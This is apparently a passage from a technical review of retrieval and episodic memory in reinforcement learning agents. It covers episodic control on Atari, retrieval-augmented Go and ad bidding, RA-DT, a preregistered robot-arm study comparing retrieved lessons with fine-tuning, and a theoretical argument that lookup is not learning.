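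On all five Atari games tested, the episodic agent learned faster at first than DQN and A3C, another DeepMind agent with a neural network. Many of the states were exact repeats, from 10% in Frostbite and River Raid to 60% in Q\*bert, because these games always respond to the same actions in the same way. The agent could therefore do well partly by replaying its best game. Exact repeats can't explain the results in Labyrinth, a three-dimensional environment where they made up less than 0.1% of states. On a task of collecting apples and avoiding lemons, the episodic agent needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a level that took A3C over 40 million steps. In a maze with very few rewards, the episodic agent achieved an average score above zero after 20 to 30 million frames, while A3C never did.

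Agents with learned networks eventually overtook the episodic agent on Q\*bert, River Raid and the simplest Labyrinth task. Blundell and colleagues suggest that as games get longer, each game adds relatively less new experience, while a network can apply what it has learned to states far from any stored state.

The max in the update rule also makes the agent overvalue actions with random outcomes. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 2, and another gives 10 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. After ten tries of the risky action, there is a 65% chance that it has given 10 at least once. Its entry is then 10 and can never fall, so the agent keeps choosing the worse action. More experience makes this mistake more likely. The Atari games and Labyrinth levels did not reveal this weakness because their rewards and transitions are not random.

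### From the best memory to a weighted average

*Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) replaced the fixed measure of similarity with a learned one. A neural network turns the screen into an embedding $h$, and each action has its own memory of embeddings $h_i$ and values $v_i$. The estimated value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{k(h,h_i)}{\sum_j k(h,h_j)}.$$

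*Faster Deep Q-learning using Neural Episodic Control* (2018) gives the kernel $k$ as $1/(\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is a constant. If $\delta$ is negligible and the memory holds values of 10 and 2 at squared distances of 1 and 3, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the estimate is 8. New experience moves a stored value part of the way towards the latest estimate, so values can fall as well as rise. When the memory is full, the agent overwrites the entry that has gone longest without being among the nearest neighbours.

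This is the same kind of local average that kNN-LM uses for words. Reinforcement learning had borrowed local methods from statistics much earlier. In locally weighted learning for control, an agent fits a simple model to similar past states to predict what each action would do. The error rates for local regression suggest that both methods need a good embedding when states have many dimensions.

Kernel-based reinforcement learning, which Dirk Ormoneit and Śaunak Sen described in 2002, can combine parts of different attempts, which the table of best returns can't do. It looks at similar stored states and averages the reward that followed each one plus the estimated value of the next state. Suppose one attempt went from A through B to a reward of 1, and another went from C through B to a reward of 10. The table gives the route from A through B a value of 1, while the kernel method gives it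 10 because it joins the start of the first attempt to the end of the second. If A also offers a safe reward of 5, an agent using the table will usually take that and may never discover the better route.

Lengyel and Dayan had already noted that averaging over many similar episodes makes the result more like general knowledge than the memory of one event. *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) criticises episodic control and its successors for a different reason. These methods rely on episodic predictions alone and cannot switch to a slower learner when its predictions are better. One solution is to give the retrieved experience to a network that learns how much to rely on it.

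### Fifty million Go positions

*Large-Scale Retrieval for Reinforcement Learning* (Humphreys, Guez and colleagues, 2022) applies retrieval to Go on a 9 × 9 board. Even this small version has about $10^{38}$ possible games, so exact matches are rare after the opening. A strong program played 3.5 million games against itself, and the researchers stored 15% of the positions, about 50 million. Each entry also holds the next ten moves, the final board and the winner.

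The system uses the neighbours as follows:

1. A separate network, trained on the same games and then frozen, turns the current position into a vector of 512 numbers.
2. An approximate search finds the $N$ stored positions with the closest vectors.
3. A small network reads each neighbour together with the current position and produces an embedding $e_i$.
4. The system adds these up, divides by $\sqrt{N}$ and joins the result to the embedding of the current position, $o$:

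$$s = \left[\,o,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\right].$$

5. The rest of the network uses $s$ to predict the winner and the next moves, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose a move.

During training, the researchers split the datastore in two and retrieved each position's neighbours from the half that did not contain its game. The baseline was the same network with all neighbour inputs set to zero, so it used the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation.

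Retrieval made the predictions of moves and winners more accurate at every network size and with every number of neighbours tested, and the gain extended beyond openings. With tree search, retrieval also clearly raised the win rate against Pachi, a program that plays better than strong amateurs. Because the stored positions came from the training games, the gain in prediction accuracy is an access benefit. The main other difference from the baseline is that the baseline did not use the frozen network that computes the vectors.

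Changing the datastore after training had a large effect. The network had trained with half of the positions at a time, and its predictions improved when it could search all of them. When it could search only 1%, its predictions were worse than the baseline's. A network that has learned to rely on close neighbours can apparently do badly when it retrieves distant ones.

Positions from games against Pachi were further from their nearest neighbours than positions from the test set. Humphreys and colleagues therefore added about 600,000 positions from earlier games against Pachi, which enlarged the datastore by just over 1%. The win rate rose without further training. This gain is closer to a novelty premium, since the new entries showed how this opponent plays. Using only the new entries worked less well than using both sets.

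Another test replaced the neighbours with random ones. Without tree search, the network did worse than the baseline. With tree search, it still did better than the baseline, though not as well as with real neighbours. So some of the benefit against Pachi must have come from what the weights learned during training, much as training with retrieval seems to have improved NVIDIA's InstructRetro even without its encoder. Tree search also made the system more robust to poor neighbours. Without tree search, retrieval from the original datastore raised the win rate only slightly.

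### Retrieved bids

A simpler way to use past actions is to treat them as suggestions. *DRIVE* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that bids for advertising space. A transformer proposes several bids, and a retriever adds bids that preceded high returns in similar past situations. A separate network, the critic, estimates the value of each candidate, and the system makes the bid with the highest estimate. The table gives the total value of the advertising won at each budget.

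| Budget | Transformer alone | Retrieved bids and critic | Transformer's bids and critic | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 196.4 | 185.4 | 205.4 | 211.8 |
| 75% | 290.1 | 281.9 | 296.7 | 297.0 |
| 100% | 371.9 | 370.4 | 378.4 | 399.0 |
| 125% | 450.3 | 449.1 | 461.3 | 475.4 |
| 150% | 519.8 | 490.3 | 532.2 | 550.6 |

The last two columns nearly isolate the effect of retrieval. Retrieval added 5.4% at the full budget, 3% to 3.5% at three other budgets and almost nothing at 75%. Retrieved bids alone did worse than the transformer alone at every budget, so past actions were useful as extra options but not as a replacement for the policy. The full system also gives the critic more candidates to choose from, which could help regardless of their source. A fairer control would add the same number of extra bids from the transformer.

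Cui and colleagues introduce retrieval to make bids reliable where data are sparse. On a sparse version of the benchmark, however, the full system averaged 36.08, almost the same as the 36.06 averaged by CQL, an older method without retrieval.

### Looking up one's own attempts

The Go and bidding systems began with large collections of recorded games or bids. Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, asked whether an agent could start a new task with an empty datastore, fill it with its own attempts and improve without any change to its weights. A decision transformer predicts the next action from recent states, actions and rewards and from the return it should aim for. Their version, RA-DT, also retrieves fragments of past attempts, including what happened next. It ranks them by

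$$\text{similarity} + \alpha \times \text{return of the whole attempt},$$

so that it prefers successful attempts to failures that look just as relevant.

In one test, the agent must find an invisible goal in an empty room and sees only its own coordinates. Over 40 attempts at each of 20 new goals, RA-DT came close to the best possible score in a 10 × 10 room. It also beat the other methods in larger rooms, though its scores were well below the best possible. An ordinary decision transformer did not improve from one attempt to the next. In mazes outside the training data, RA-DT was the only method that improved over 30 attempts, but its final reward was about 0.4, compared with 0.65 in the training mazes.

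No method improved with practice on new tasks from two sets of simulated robot tasks or from Procgen, a set of video games. RA-DT had higher average scores than the other methods on these tasks. But its scores did not rise as the datastore filled up, so the advantage probably came from training with retrieval rather than from learning through its own attempts.

Schmied and colleagues offer several possible reasons. In the empty room, the agent can learn the goal only from memory, whereas on the harder tasks it can see the whole state and needs memory less. The agent had also trained on few kinds of task. Because it learned only to predict the next recorded action, it may not be able to tell good actions from bad ones and can repeat a poor attempt from its context.

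### The same experience in weights or in context

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, October 2026) used a simulated robot arm to compare the two places where experience can be kept. Tu registered the main hypotheses and tests before training any model. The arm has to come within 5 centimetres of a cube. Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, uses the camera image to choose where the arm should move. After each attempt it writes a lesson, and in later attempts it retrieves the lessons from similar situations, along with the first camera image from each.

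The model succeeded 49% of the time with this memory and 22% without it. Tu then trained four sets of added weights on the successful and unsuccessful moves the model made with memory. The training text differed in whether it included the model's reasoning, the main points of the retrieved lessons, both or neither. The table shows successes in 100 attempts.

| Training text | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
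|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 25 | 53 |
| Reasoning and actions | 15 | 49 |
| Lessons and actions | 19 | 55 |
| Lessons, reasoning and actions | 26 | 53 |
| No added training | – | 48 |

The main registered test compared training on lessons, reasoning and actions with training on actions alone. The difference was one point, with a 95% confidence interval from −11 to +13. Tu points out that the test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting even a ten-point effect. Tu withdraws the claim that training puts the memory into the weights, but does not conclude that the claim is false. Together, the scores without retrieval are more informative. All four models had learned from an agent that succeeded about half the time, but none succeeded in more than 26 attempts.

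Attaching the lessons raised success by 27 to 36 points with the same weights. Tu had not originally registered any of these same-weights comparisons. The registered test compared the model trained on reasoning and actions, with retrieval, to the one trained on lessons, reasoning and actions, without retrieval. The model with retrieval scored 23 points higher. After seeing these results, Tu registered the retrieval tests for the other three sets of weights and for the model without added training before running them. Tu had expected the model without added training to do worse than the trained one, but they scored 48 and 49.

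The model's first moves may explain this result. Without memory, its first sideways move averaged −23.5 units. Training changed this to between −16 and −18, close to the average with memory. With retrieval, the moves varied more between starting positions and correlated with the correction each position needed. Tu concludes that training transferred the average correction, while retrieval supplied the right one for each case.

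Tu's further claim that weights can only replace such a rule with a constant is too strong, because a network can compute different actions for different images. This one had few trainable weights and learned from only 992 successful moves, and either limit could explain why it failed to learn the finer corrections. The two kinds of memory also differed in form, since only the retrieved lessons came with pictures. The experiment had no control with irrelevant lessons, which would have shown how much of the gain came from a longer prompt.

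On a harder task with two arms, retrieval raised success only from 14 to 20 in 100. The confidence interval for the gain, from −4.5 to +16.4 points, includes zero. The datastore was smaller, with 100 lessons instead of 547, and retrieval mostly helped when the arm started close to its target.

### Lookup and rules

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that this kind of lookup should not be called learning. They compare it to writing a lesson in a diary and having to find the right page before using it, whereas a person who has learned the lesson can use it anywhere. Physics students sort problems by appearance, such as whether they involve a slope, while experts sort them by principle, such as conservation of energy. An agent with frozen weights may collect thousands of examples without learning to sort by principle.

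Their theorem turns this into a comparison of how much data each method needs. Suppose a task combines any two of $k$ items, so there are $N = k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and the datastore holds $n$ of them. The agent answers stored pairs correctly. On the rest, the model's accuracy is at most $\bar\alpha$, however good the retrieved examples are. Its overall accuracy is then at most

$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\bar\alpha,$$

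and reaching an accuracy of $1-\delta$ takes at least

$$n \ge \frac{1-\delta-\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}\,N$$

stored pairs. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs. If $\bar\alpha$ is 0.5 and the target is 90%, the datastore needs 3,960 of them. A learner that fits the rule in its weights may need far fewer, because its requirement depends on the complexity of the rule instead of the number of pairs.

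Most of the result follows from the assumption about $\bar\alpha$. If the rule is to add two numbers and keep the last two digits, for example, a capable model might recognise it from five retrieved examples and answer every pair correctly. Then $\bar\alpha$ would be close to 1 and the theorem would set no minimum. The theorem also assumes that an ideal learner, known to be able to express the rule, trains the weights, which may be nothing like ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

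Xu and colleagues accept that models can infer rules from examples in their context, and limit their claim about performance to tasks where models do this badly. They maintain that a model loses an inferred rule when the examples are removed from its context. That is true by definition if the weights never change, but it matters little for a system that always has its datastore. A datastore can contain rules, such as written lessons or programs, as well as cases.

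The experiments on agents support each side in part. Blundell's agent reuses cases without forming rules, and networks that can generalise more widely overtook it on some tasks. The Go network has to interpret retrieved positions that differ from the one on the board, so it does more than copy. However, it learned to do this in training, so the result does not show that it can infer a new rule from retrieved cases. Schmied and colleagues say it is unclear whether RA-DT learns from its context or copies from it.

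In Tu's study, retrieval worked much better than training on the same agent's experience, but an agent can adapt a correction from a similar attempt without learning a general rule. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which agents did better with their reflections stored in weights than in an external memory, and the gap was wider on new types of question. Tu also cites a study of agents that operate computer programs, in which facts and procedures worked better when placed in the context and lessons worked better when stored in the weights.

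None of these experiments directly tests whether an agent can combine ideas it has met only separately. Xu and colleagues propose a test that would compare agents that use retrieved examples, retrieved rules, updated weights or a mixture of these, all with the same experience and computation. They say that if an agent with frozen weights consistently matched one with updated weights, this would refute their claim about performance in that domain.
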